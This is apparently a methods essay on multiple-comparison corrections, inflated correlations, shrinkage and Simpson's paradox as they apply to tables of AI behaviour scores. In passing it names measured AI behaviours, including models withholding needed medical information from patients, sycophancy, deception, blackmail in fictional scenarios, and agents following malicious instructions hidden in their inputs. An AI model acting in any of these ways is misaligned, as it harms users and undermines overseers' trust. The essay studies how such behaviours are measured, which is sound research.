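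|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard benchmarks | 15 | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| Emergent and a standard benchmark | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Critical and a standard benchmark | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Recovery and a standard benchmark | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Two ProactBench scores | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 36 | 33 | 33 | 26 |

Benjamini-Hochberg removed no pairs, because so many p-values were low that the threshold for the 33rd lowest was 0.046. Holm's method removed seven pairs, including all three remaining correlations between Recovery and a standard benchmark. Harfi and colleagues took this as statistical support for their claim that Recovery measures something the standard benchmarks do not.

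The claim may be true, but failing Holm's test is poor evidence for it. A correlation can fail because it is small or because there are too few models to detect it. After 26 pairs had passed, the next one needed a p-value of 0.005 or less, which with 16 models takes a correlation of about 0.65. The three Recovery correlations that passed before correction must therefore lie between about 0.50 and 0.65. Even a true correlation of 0.70 would miss that threshold more than a third of the time. If the benchmark had covered 100 models, correlations of the same size would have passed easily, and the same argument would have led to the opposite conclusion.

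Harfi and colleagues also compared the correlations directly, which is much better evidence. The standard benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.83 on average, while Recovery correlated with them at 0.51. A bootstrap over the 16 models gave a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.57 for the gap between these averages. Recovery therefore probably correlates less with the standard benchmarks than they do with one another, but the gap could be small, and an average correlation of 0.51 is still far from independence.

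Noise does not seem to be the main explanation for this gap, though it could produce one like it, since random scores do not correlate with anything. Harfi and colleagues scored each model at about 191 points in the Recovery conversations, and sampling error from the limited number of points accounts for only about 6% of the variance in pass rates between models.

Another of their analyses cannot rule out noise. It ranked the nine scores by how much information each added to those already chosen. Recovery came second, and it stayed in the top three in 97% of bootstrap samples. But a column of random numbers would also rank highly, because the other scores cannot predict it.

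The result of a correction can also depend on how the analyst calculates a score. Harfi and colleagues published both the share of responses that passed and a weighted score that gives half credit for partial passes. With the pass rates, the correlation between Recovery and Critical is 0.73 and the p-value is about 0.0008, which is below even Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0014 for 36 pairs. With the weighted scores, the correlation is 0.64 and the p-value is about 0.007, which is above the 0.005 that Holm's method required after 26 pairs had passed. Both scores are sensible, and the data give no reason to prefer one.

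In an appendix, Harfi and colleagues report a much stronger correlation but treat it as no relationship. They tested whether Recovery only measured sycophancy, the tendency to be agreeable at the expense of substance. For eight models, they compared Recovery scores with the share of each model's failures that were empty pleasantries. The correlation was -0.23. After they controlled for performance on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, it was -0.71, with an interval from -1.00 to 0.07. They described the two measures as "decoupled", presumably because the interval includes zero. But it also includes almost every possible negative correlation, and eight models are too few to show that the two are unrelated.

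### Whether to correct at all

Some statisticians think routine correction does more harm than good. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued against it in a short 1990 paper, *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons*. He pointed out that corrections reduce false positives among unrelated pairs but also hide real relationships. He argued that they assume a "universal null hypothesis", in which chance is the first explanation for everything, and that this assumption makes little sense in a world that follows regular laws. In his view, researchers should be willing to explore leads that may turn out to be wrong.

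Sander Greenland and James Robins replied in the same journal a year later. They accepted Rothman's advice for researchers who only want to report and interpret data, provided those researchers stop reading p-values as long-run error rates. But they thought adjustments that borrow information across comparisons could give better results when the purpose is to make a set of decisions.

Controlling the FDR also addresses part of Rothman's objection, because it does not require assuming that chance explains the whole table. When many pairs are related, the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold becomes less strict, as it did in ProactBench. Rothman's argument is strongest when readers see every result and can judge each lead for themselves, and weaker when they see only the ten most interesting pairs from a heat map of 666.

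Another difficulty is deciding which tests to correct together. Benjamini and Yekutieli discuss a 1979 study of low-level lead exposure, which compared children with higher and lower levels of lead in their teeth on 35 outcomes. The outcomes fell into three groups: teachers' ratings of behaviour, intelligence test scores, and measures of verbal processing and reaction time. A familywise correction within each group left six significant outcomes. Critics wanted one correction for all 35, which left two. The dispute mattered because the study had contributed to a review of US standards for lead exposure.

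The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure gave nine significant outcomes either way. FDR control is often less sensitive to how an analyst groups the tests, because a group with its own share of real effects adds discoveries as well as tests. Adding many unrelated items would still make a difference, so an AI developer who measured 20 irrelevant behaviours would find it harder to establish a correlation between two relevant ones.

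*Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (2012), by Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima, proposes estimating all the effects together in a multilevel model, which treats them as draws from a common distribution. The model moves each estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the data are noisier or the effects vary less. Classical corrections, by contrast, leave each estimate unchanged and require stronger evidence before calling it significant.

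In the simplest version for correlations, an analyst converts each one to Fisher's scale and assumes that the true values are normally distributed around zero with variance τ². The sampling variance is σ² = 1/(n − 3), and the analyst multiplies each estimate by τ²/(τ² + σ²). With 87 respondents and τ = 0.1, this factor is 0.46, so an observed correlation of 0.36 becomes 0.17. This adjustment makes the estimate more conservative and counteracts selection inflation, the tendency of results picked for being large to overstate the true effect.

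The result depends on the assumed distribution. If one pair is closely related and the other 90 are unrelated, the model will pull its estimate of the real correlation too far towards zero. A careful analysis would also have to account for the dependence between pairs that share an item.

In his blog post *Psychometrics corner*, Gelman recommended a multilevel model for a student's project on which of 37 vocabulary-learning strategies correlated with a larger vocabulary. The student's teacher, Anouschka Foltz, had asked about such a model because she was worried about false positives from 37 separate correlations. One commenter, Tim Bock, suggested computing the 37 correlations anyway and correcting them using the false discovery rate (FDR). He wrote that a multilevel model would take the student a lot of time and increase the risk of making mistakes and confusing reviewers. Another commenter,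 Sean Mackinnon, noted that the strategies fell into five groups and proposed combining the items within each group, leaving only five correlations to test.

Mackinnon's suggestion is attractive for evaluation tables, where many behaviours are variants of one another, as long as researchers choose the groups before looking at the correlations. For an exploratory search, Benjamini-Hochberg is a reasonable default if the analyst also reports the number of pairs and an interval for each correlation. Someone who named two or three pairs in advance has less to correct for. No correction can account for the analyses a researcher would have run if the data had looked different, which is the problem Gelman and Loken describe.

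### Pairs of behaviours and pairs of models

Recent software for AI evaluations often includes these corrections, but usually for comparing models rather than for testing correlations between questions. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that compares every pair of models and applies Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg to the results. As a demonstration, Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction across all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant, including the gap of 0.8 percentage points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

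Nine models make 36 pairs, as do ProactBench's nine scores, but the two sets of comparisons answer different questions. Chandrahas asked whether one model is better than another on a single test, while Harfi and colleagues asked whether models that do well on one test also do well on another. Even conclusive evidence that model A is more honest and less sycophantic than model B doesn't show that honesty and sycophancy are related across models in general.

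The sample size also differs. Each question is an observation when comparing models, so a developer can get more precise results by adding questions, but each model is an observation when correlating behaviours. Adding questions to ProactBench would make each model's score more accurate, but the correlations would still be calculated from only 16 models.

Corrections can change a ranking even when there are many questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction.

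Mandujano Reyes also simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Uncorrected comparisons of all six pairs produced at least one false positive 19% of the time. Independent tests would have done so 26% of the time, but these comparisons overlapped, with each model appearing in three. The Bonferroni correction reduced the rate from 19% to 4%. These figures describe the risk of ranking models wrongly, and a report can apply such a correction to its leaderboard while still including an uncorrected heat map of behaviours.

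## Why the correlations that stand out are usually too large

A correction for multiple tests helps decide whether a correlation is real, but it doesn't make the estimate of its strength more accurate. In a small survey, only a strong observed correlation can pass the correction, so those that pass usually overstate the true correlation.

In a survey of 24 models, an observed correlation must be stronger than about 0.40 to have a p-value below 0.05. If the true correlation between two behaviours is 0.20, sampling error pushes the observed correlation above 0.40 about 15% of the time, and its average size in those cases is 0.49. A researcher who reports only significant correlations will therefore either miss this one or report it as at least twice its true size.

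This is selection inflation, and it doesn't require any mistake or dishonesty. Before anyone looks at the results, each correlation is about as likely to be too low as too high. The bias comes from paying attention only to the high ones. The table below uses Fisher's formula to show the same effect for other true correlations, again with 24 rows.

| True correlation | Chance of p < 0.05 | Average size when significant | Share of significant results with the wrong sign |
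|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7% | 0.48 | 10% |
| 0.20 | 15% | 0.49 | 1% |
| 0.30 | 29% | 0.51 | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 71% | 0.57 | almost none |

The average significant correlation hardly changes, even though the true correlation rises fivefold. So a significant correlation of about 0.5 in a table of 24 models is poor evidence about whether the true value is 0.1 or 0.5. More rows help a good deal. With 87 respondents, a true correlation of 0.20 produces a significant result 46% of the time, and the observed correlation in those cases averages 0.29.

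Stricter thresholds make the inflation worse. With a Bonferroni correction for the 666 pairs in *Pressure Reveals Character*, a correlation must reach about 0.72 to count as significant. A pair with a true correlation of 0.50 would pass only about 5% of the time, and when it did, its measured correlation would average 0.76.

The same thing happens when someone picks the darkest cells of a heat map without testing anything. Suppose all 666 pairs had a true correlation of 0.54, the average in that table, and their errors were independent. The strongest observed correlation would typically be about 0.85 and the weakest slightly below zero. The true correlations do seem to differ, since about 5% of the observed ones were negative and this scenario would make only 0.3% negative. But they probably differ by less than the observed ones do.

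### Errors of magnitude and of sign

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, named the two ways a significant result can mislead about a real effect. A type M error is an error of magnitude, and a type S error is an error of sign. To measure these errors, they imagine repeating a study many times with the same design and keeping only the significant results. The exaggeration ratio is the average absolute size of those results divided by the size of the true effect. The type S error rate is the share of those results with the wrong sign.

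The exaggeration ratio and the chance of a sign error both depend on power, the probability that the study will detect the effect. At 80% power, the usual target in medical research, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12 and sign errors almost never happen. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and sign errors become one below about 10%.

Their main example is a study of 2,972 people which reported that very attractive parents had more daughters. In the most attractive group, 56% of first-born children were girls, compared with 48% in the others (p = 0.015). Other research on the sex ratio at birth has mostly found differences of about one percentage point or less, and the study's sample was far too small to measure an effect of that size. If the true difference were one point, a statistically significant result from this study would have the wrong sign 19% of the time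 and would overstate the difference eightfold on average.

The calculation needs a realistic guess at the true effect from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may already be inflated. For example, AE Studio found a correlation of 0.19 between discounting future money and favouring theoretical alignment work. A true correlation of 0.10 would be plausible for two loosely related attitudes. About 20% of surveys with 125 respondents would find such a correlation significant, and their estimates would average 0.22. AE Studio's result is therefore about what a much weaker true correlation would produce once someone had picked it out for being significant.

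Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, admitted that he would not usually do these calculations in his own work because he prefers not to summarise results by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, because the original paper recommends them both before and after collecting data. Lakens quotes a description of them as having "rhetorical value" for designing studies and interpreting results. That description seems to fit their use here, since they show how misleading a significant correlation could be under a stated assumption but don't produce a better estimate of the correlation.

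### How long a correlation takes to settle

Psychologists have studied the same problem by watching correlations change as a sample grows. *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* (Schönbrodt and Perugini, 2013) describes an online study that measured two motives, hope of power and fear of losing control. The correlation between the two motives was 0.69 after 20 participants (p < 0.001) and 0.26 after 274. Other correlations in the same data went from significant in one direction to significant in the other.

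Schönbrodt and Perugini simulated a population of a million people for each of seven true correlations. They drew 100,000 samples from each population and recalculated the correlation after every added person, from 20 people up to 1,000. A correlation counted as stable once it had come within 0.10 of the true value and stayed there. For a true correlation of 0.2, 80% of the samples were stable by 238 people. For 0.5 it took 143 people, and for 0.7 it took 65.

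The original code had a misplaced parenthesis, so it measured the tolerance of 0.10 in ordinary correlations, although the paper said it used Fisher's scale. Schönbrodt and Perugini's *corEvol*, which contains the corrected code, gives results for both scales. On Fisher's scale, the required sample is about 260 people whatever the true correlation. They now think ordinary correlations are the better choice, in which case the published figures would not need to change.

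Few evaluation tables could meet this standard, since there may not be 238 distinct models to test. A looser standard is achievable for strong correlations. If an error of 0.20 is acceptable, estimating a true correlation of 0.5 requires 34 models, and weaker correlations require about twice as many. A table of 24 models is too small even for a correlation of 0.5.

### The dispute over brain scans

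The best-known argument about selection inflation is about functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI uses blood oxygen to estimate activity in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. By the 2000s, researchers were reporting very strong correlations between brain activity and personality or emotion. One study of 13 people found a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in one brain region.

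Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, argued that many of these correlations were too high to be credible. Noise weakens a correlation by a factor that depends on the reliability of the two measures:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that would recur if the same person took the test again. Vul and colleagues estimated it at no more than about 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for fMRI measures. Even a perfect true correlation between the two should then appear as about 0.74 on average, yet many published correlations were higher.

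To find out why, Vul and colleagues collected 55 articles with 274 significant correlations and asked the authors how they had calculated them. Of the 53 who replied, 28 had used the same data both to find voxels that correlated with the personality measure and to report the correlation for those voxels. Vul and colleagues called this nonindependent analysis, which is like choosing the darkest cell of a heat map and quoting its value as an estimate.

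Several replies appeared in the same issue of the journal. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) defended searching the whole brain as a valid one-step method for identifying regions that correlate with a trait. *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (Nichols and Poline, 2009) argued that Vul et al.'s case was overstated and came down to points neuroimagers already knew, including the need to account for multiple tests. *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (2009) described the problem as a form of selection bias that was neither new nor unique to fMRI.

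These replies are compatible with the charge that the reported correlations were too strong. A properly corrected search can be a good way to find a region that correlates with a trait and still give a poor estimate of the correlation's strength.

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but blamed small samples and strict thresholds more than circular analysis. Suppose researchers choose ten brain regions in advance, so the analysis isn't circular, and activity in each region has a true correlation of 0.4 with a trait. With 20 people and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.005, each region has a 13% chance of passing. Only correlations of at least 0.6 pass, and these average 0.69. Yarkoni also cites two studies by Gray and colleagues. The first, with 14 people, found correlations from -0.63 to -0.84 between a personality trait and activity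 in one region. The second, with 53 people, found a correlation of -0.28.

Yarkoni's other point matters more for reading a heat map. If a trait correlates weakly with activity in half the brain, a small study will detect only a few places, and all of them will look strong, so the researchers may conclude that the trait depends on a few specific regions. The same could happen with AI behaviours. Suppose deception has a true correlation of 0.5 with flattery and 0.3 with overconfidence. In a table of 24 models, the first correlation would be significant 71% of the time and the second 29%. If the sampling errors in the two correlations were independent, about half of such tables would show a significant correlation between deception and flattery but not between deception and overconfidence. An analyst might take this for a distinction between two kinds of behaviour.

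### Fifty thousand people

Much larger brain studies later made it possible to check how inflated the early correlations were. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used three datasets with about 50,000 people in total. In its main analysis, of 3,928 children, the median correlation between a brain measure and a psychological or demographic one was 0.01. The strongest 1% of correlations were above 0.06, and the strongest to replicate in separate data was 0.16.

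The median brain imaging study has about 25 people. Marek and colleagues drew small samples from large datasets and estimated that a correlation from a study of that size has a 99% interval of about ±0.52, so two such studies could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same association. Even with 1,000 people, half of the significant associations were at least double their value in the full sample. When Marek and colleagues split 3,928 children into two equal groups, only about a quarter of the associations with p < 0.05 in one group were also significant in the other.

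Strict thresholds caused the same problem that Yarkoni had described. Correcting for multiple tests reduced false positives but also made significant results less likely to replicate, because it selected the most inflated ones. More lenient thresholds reduced the inflation but increased sign errors. Detecting the strongest 1% of associations with 80% power would take about 2,200 people without correction and 9,500 with a Bonferroni correction.

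In *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025) argue that even these estimates are too optimistic. Samples drawn from a dataset share its chance correlations, so their results tend to match the full dataset's more closely than new data would. When Burns and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 simulated people whose brain measures and behaviour were unrelated, it estimated power at 63% instead of the correct 5%. They think that testing brain measures one at a time requires tens of thousands of people, and recommend drawing samples no larger than about 10% of the dataset.

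There may be other ways to get reliable results. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) defended methods that combine signals from many brain regions into one prediction, in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) argued for better study design, in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*.

Correlations between AI behaviours can be far stronger than those between brains and traits, so they should usually be less inflated. The average correlation in *Pressure Reveals Character* is 0.54, and a typical pair would be overstated by only about 10% when significant. The brain studies are a closer guide to tables where most behaviours are weakly related, or to weak correlations that remain after adjusting for general ability.

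### A trade-off that disappeared

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example of small-sample correlations in AI research. It is an audit of safety tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. Wang, Han and colleagues ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models, released by nine developers in 2024 or 2025, to find out whether a developer choosing a model could rely on one benchmark in place of another.

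In the first benchmark, R-Judge, a model labels 571 records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it is working with. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful multi-step tasks. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the main comparison covered the other three benchmarks and 18 models. Wang and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used Spearman's correlation throughout and ran each model once per benchmark.

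The correlation between safety on AgentHarm and specificity on R-Judge (the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels safe) was -0.64 with the first seven models, but +0.02 with all 18. The first result looked like a trade-off and had an obvious explanation, since a model cautious enough to refuse harmful tasks might also see danger in harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues then drew random groups of seven from the 18 models. In a quarter of the draws, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction. Burns and colleagues' warning applies here, since each draw contained more than a third of the models, but a simple calculation gives the same answer. If two behaviours are unrelated, a sample of seven models will produce a Pearson correlation at least that strong about 25% of the time. The original correlation of -0.64 was not significant, because with seven models it would need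 to be about 0.75 in either direction.

The two scores may still be related. Fisher's formula gives an interval of about -0.45 to 0.48 around the later correlation, which includes a moderate trade-off. The estimate also depends on which developers' models are in the table, ranging from -0.22 to 0.39 when any one developer is left out.

Another early correlation, between specificity on R-Judge and MMLU, was harder to dismiss. It was 0.85 in the first nine models, with a p-value of about 0.004 and an interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.97. In 20 models it was 0.16, well outside that interval. One possible reason is that the correlation stood out among several. Wang and colleagues examined four scores for R-Judge and two knowledge tests, and an interval calculated for a single planned comparison is too narrow for the most striking of several. The first nine models may also have been an unusual group,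 in which case no interval calculated from them would have been a good guide to the rest.

The audit contains two later examples of the same decline. Across 18 models, R-Judge specificity correlated at 0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, after adjustment for knowledge and reasoning. Across 25 models, the correlation was 0.23, below the 0.30 cut-off that Wang and colleagues had set for pursuing it. The correlation between capability and behaviour in those scenarios was -0.44 in the original 21 models, +0.07 in 19 new ones, and -0.16 in all 40. Neither change is clearly more than chance, and newer models may really behave differently, but we would expect correlations inflated by selection to shrink in new data.

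Longer tests would not have fixed this, because the scores were already fairly precise. When Wang and colleagues randomly split the questions of each of the three main benchmarks in half, the two halves ranked the models almost identically.

The strongest adjusted correlation in the audit was 0.72, between AgentHarm and a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests when users try to bypass their safeguards. The correlation is probably real, since both tests measure willingness to help with something harmful and the p-value was 0.0005. But 0.72 is probably too high, because it was the largest of nine such correlations, each from about 20 models, and Wang and colleagues estimate that a study of 18 models can reliably detect only correlations of 0.62 or more.

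### Very small tables and single models

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) had an even smaller table. It tests whether AI models withhold medical information that a patient needs. For example, a model might give a doctor a schedule for tapering off a sedative but refuse to give it to a patient who is about to run out of pills. Gringras ranked the models by how much safety training they seemed to have had, and predicted before the main run that those with more would show a larger gap between their answers to doctors and their answers to patients.

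After one model was excluded for returning empty answers, five remained. The correlation was 0.10, with a 90% interval from -0.79 to 0.85. Gringras reported, correctly, that the data supported neither the prediction nor the absence of a relationship. Registering the prediction in advance prevented a search through other pairs, but five models were still too few to be informative. A significant result would have required a correlation of about 0.90. If the true correlation were 0.5, the study would have either failed to detect it or estimated it at nearly twice its true size.

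In a small table, a correlation may depend on a single row. Ozaki (2026), in *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work*, tested whether larger models are better at tasks such as checking manuscripts against a journal's rules. On a task of finding errors in figures, model size and score had a Pearson correlation of +0.41 across 11 models. Removing one small, older model, which found one error out of five, changed the correlation to -0.31.

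Neither +0.41 nor -0.31 is good evidence of the correlation's size, because 11 models are too few to distinguish the two. Removing models until the correlation changes would also be a forking path. Ozaki switched to rank correlations for all the tasks and found none stronger than 0.19. Recalculating a correlation with each row left out in turn is a quick check, and a change of sign is a good reason not to interpret the correlation.

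Having many models does not remove the problem if there are also many items to choose from. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with about 5,000 questions in total. They wanted to find short sets of questions that could replace the full benchmarks. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, describes the probability that a model gives the safe answer to a question as

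P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's underlying level of safety on that benchmark, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. Questions with high discrimination are more useful, so anyone shortening a benchmark will look for the highest values of a.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly divided the models into two halves and estimated each question's discrimination separately in each half. They took the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked their estimates in the second. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the questions kept only 28% of their discrimination on average over ten random splits. On HarmBench, a similar benchmark, they kept 38%. Part of the reason is that when a question happens to separate the models in one half perfectly, the estimate of its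 discrimination, a, grows without limit. The question then ranks at the top, even though it might not separate other models as well.

### Shrinkage

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues greatly reduced this inflation by adding priors, which are assumptions made before seeing the data about which values are plausible. Their prior for discrimination makes extremely high values unlikely, so a question's estimate is extremely high only if the evidence is strong. With this and a similar prior related to difficulty, the top 25 questions kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. The estimates for most other questions hardly changed.

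The higher figures mean that the first estimates were less exaggerated, so the estimates fell less in the second half. Higher figures alone do not mean that the method chose better questions. Less exaggerated estimates are still a large improvement for someone deciding how far to trust a short test.

This is an example of shrinkage, which moves noisy estimates towards a more typical value. The multilevel model for correlations described earlier moved them towards zero. In a table where most behaviours are related, it makes more sense to move them towards the table's average:

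shrunken z = z̄ + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (z − z̄)

Here z̄ is the average of all the correlations on Fisher's scale, τ² is the variance of the true correlations, and σ² is the sampling variance. An analyst can estimate τ² from the table because the observed variance of the z values is roughly τ² + σ². With 24 models, σ² is 0.048. If the z values had a variance of 0.088, τ² would be about 0.040, and the analyst would multiply each z value's distance from z̄ by 0.040/0.088, or about 0.45.

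In a table with an average correlation of 0.54, this would reduce an observed correlation of 0.80 to 0.68. It would also raise one of 0.10 to 0.36, since an unusually low correlation is probably partly due to chance.

The result depends heavily on the other correlations in the table. In the example at the start of this section, the true correlation was 0.20 and the typical significant result from 24 models was 0.49. With the same τ² of 0.040, shrinkage would reduce that 0.49 to 0.24 if the other correlations were spread around zero, but raise it to 0.52 if they were spread around 0.54. Two analysts with identical scores for the same two behaviours could therefore reach very different estimates because the other behaviours they measured were different.

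Shrinking every correlation towards the overall average is reasonable if, before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect any particular pair to correlate more strongly than the rest. But two versions of the same test should correlate strongly, and shrinkage would pull their correlation too far down. It is better to shrink correlations like this one towards their own separate average.

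If the assumed distribution is right, the shrunken estimates need no further adjustment for selection. Shrinkage will already have moved the strongest correlation in the table furthest towards the average, by about as much as chance had inflated it.

The calculation also needs an accurate figure for sampling error. Using 1/(n − 3) treats every model as an independent row. If several are versions of the same model, the real sampling error is larger and the method will shrink the correlations too little. The errors of pairs that share a behaviour are also related, which can make the estimate of τ² too low and the shrinkage too strong. If all the correlations are too high for a shared reason, such as an LLM judge that favours certain models on every behaviour, their average will be too high and shrinkage will move estimates towards the wrong value.

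An analyst can avoid most of these assumptions by estimating the correlations on models that were not used to choose the interesting pairs. One way is to choose the pairs using some of the existing models and estimate their correlations using only the others. Selection does not inflate these estimates, but they will be imprecise. If 24 models were split into two groups of 12, a correlation of 0.50 would have an interval of about -0.10 to 0.83. It is often better to use all the existing models for the search, publish the shrunken estimates, and then check them on the next models released.

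## Mixed groups and related models

A correlation can recur in new models and still mislead. Suppose half the models in an evaluation table come from a cautious developer and half from a careless one. The cautious developer's models are more honest on average and refuse more harmful requests, but within each developer's models, honesty and refusal are unrelated. The two behaviours will still correlate in the combined table, because an honest model probably came from the cautious developer, whose models tend to refuse. The same correlation will appear among next year's models if both developers keep their habits.

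The size of this effect follows from the covariance, which is the average product of two scores' distances from their column averages. Pearson's r is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. In a pooled sample, the covariance splits exactly into two parts:

total covariance = average covariance within groups + covariance between group averages

Suppose the two groups make up shares p and 1 − p of the rows, and their averages differ by Dx on the first item and Dy on the second. On the first item, the average of the group with share p lies (1 − p)Dx from the overall average, and the other group's lies pDx from it on the opposite side. Multiplying these distances by the matching ones for the second item, and weighting each group by its share, shows that the gap adds p(1 − p)²DxDy + (1 − p)p²DxDy to the covariance. This simplifies to cDxDy, where c = p(1 − p). Variances split in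 the same way, so the gap adds cDx² to the variance of the first item.

If the items are unrelated within both groups, the within-group part is zero. Let dx and dy be the gaps measured in within-group standard deviations (SDs). The pooled correlation is then:

r = c·dx·dy / √[(1 + c·dx²)(1 + c·dy²)]

For two groups of equal size, c is 0.25. If they differ by 1.5 SDs on both items, r is 0.5625/1.5625, or 0.36. A small group has less effect. With 14 experts among 87 respondents, c is 0.135, and gaps of 1 SD on both items give an r of 0.12.

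| Gap on both items | Two equal groups | 14 experts among 87 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 1 SD | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 SD | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 2 SD | 0.50 | 0.35 |

With 87 respondents, a correlation of 0.12 gives an otherwise unrelated pair of statements about a 20% chance of reaching p < 0.05. If the experts differed from the public by 1 SD on all 14 statements, about 18 of the 91 pairs would be significant, compared with 4.6 from sampling error alone. Recruiting more people makes this worse, because with ten times as many respondents in the same proportions, each pair would have about a 94% chance of reaching significance.

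The groups must differ on both items for pooling to create a correlation. If they differ in opposite directions, the correlation is negative. The simplest remedy is to subtract each group's average from its scores before calculating the correlation. This reduces precision about as much as losing one respondent would, and it still uses all 87. A correlation among the 14 experts alone would be too imprecise to interpret.

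### Reversals and group averages

Pooling can also hide a real correlation or reverse it. If two items have the same correlation within both groups, the numerator of the formula is that correlation plus c·dx·dy. For example, if the correlation is -0.3 within each of two equal groups, and one group averages 2 SDs higher on both items, the pooled correlation is (-0.3 + 1)/2, or +0.35. If the correlation is +0.3 within each group, and the groups differ by 1.1 SDs on each item but in opposite directions, the pooled correlation is almost exactly zero.

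The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) uses that name for any association that emerges, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into groups. It uses the name Yule's Association Paradox for an association that is absent in every group but appears when the groups are combined. For example, people who sleep in their clothes wake up with more headaches, but the association disappears among people who drank the same amount the night before. The honesty and refusal example is also of this kind. In a full reversal, the association within the groups is the opposite of the one in the combined data.

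Full reversals are probably uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman that put the probability of a reversal at no more than about 3%. It adds that the figure may not apply to real datasets, which researchers can divide in many ways. Pooling is more likely to make a correlation too strong or too weak than to reverse it.

The ecological fallacy is a different mistake, that of inferring a correlation among people from data in which each row is a group of people. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, used the 1930 US census to compare correlations among people with correlations among places. Among individuals aged ten and over, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203. Across the 48 states, the correlation between the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate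 residents was 0.773, and across nine larger regions it was 0.946.

Correlations among groups and among individuals can even have opposite signs. Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the United States, with a correlation of 0.118 among individuals. But states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, with a correlation of -0.526, probably because immigrants settled mostly where native-born people were well educated. A researcher who had only the state figures might have concluded that immigrants were more literate than other Americans.

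Robinson also gave an equation that connects the correlations. Rearranged, it is:

r = ηx·ηy·rB + √[(1 − ηx²)(1 − ηy²)]·rW

Here rB is the correlation between group averages, rW is the correlation within groups, and η² is the share of an item's variance that lies between groups. With two groups, rB is always 1 or -1, because two points lie on a straight line. If rW is zero, the equation then reduces to the formula for pooling two groups.

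*Pressure Reveals Character* found an average correlation of 0.54 between behaviours. According to the equation, differences between developers could produce that correlation even if no two behaviours were related among models from the same developer. This would happen if 70% of the variance in each behaviour lay between developers and the developers' averages correlated at 0.77.

The ecological fallacy is a risk in evaluation tables too, because each score is an average over many test scenarios. A strong correlation between flattery and deception across models does not show that a model is more likely to deceive a user in the conversations where it flatters them. Testing that would require scores for both behaviours in each conversation.

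### When the pooled correlation is the right one

The pooled correlation is the right one to use for predicting one score from another when nobody knows which group a row belongs to, as long as the mix of groups stays the same. If a company screens models from many developers with a cheap honesty test, only to find which ones will probably refuse harmful requests, it doesn't matter that the correlation comes from differences between developers. But the company usually knows who made each model, and can predict better by using that too.

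The mix of groups in a survey is often arbitrary. CaML's panel had 14 members because CaML invited 14 people, so a correlation in the combined sample would describe only that particular mix of people. Weighting the groups by their actual shares would help if there were a real population to match, such as everyone who works on AI safety.

For questions about cause and effect, the right choice between pooled and within-group results depends on what the groups are. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (Dai and Wang, 2025) gives the example of two kidney stone treatments, each used on 350 patients. The first succeeded in 83% of cases and the second in 78%. But the second was better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The first treatment looked better overall because 270 of its patients had small stones, which are easier to treat, compared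 with 87 of the second treatment's patients.

Here the comparison within each stone size is more informative, because stone size affects the outcome and was fixed before treatment. Splitting patients by something the treatment changes would be a mistake. If a drug works by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients with the same blood pressure after treatment would hide its benefit.

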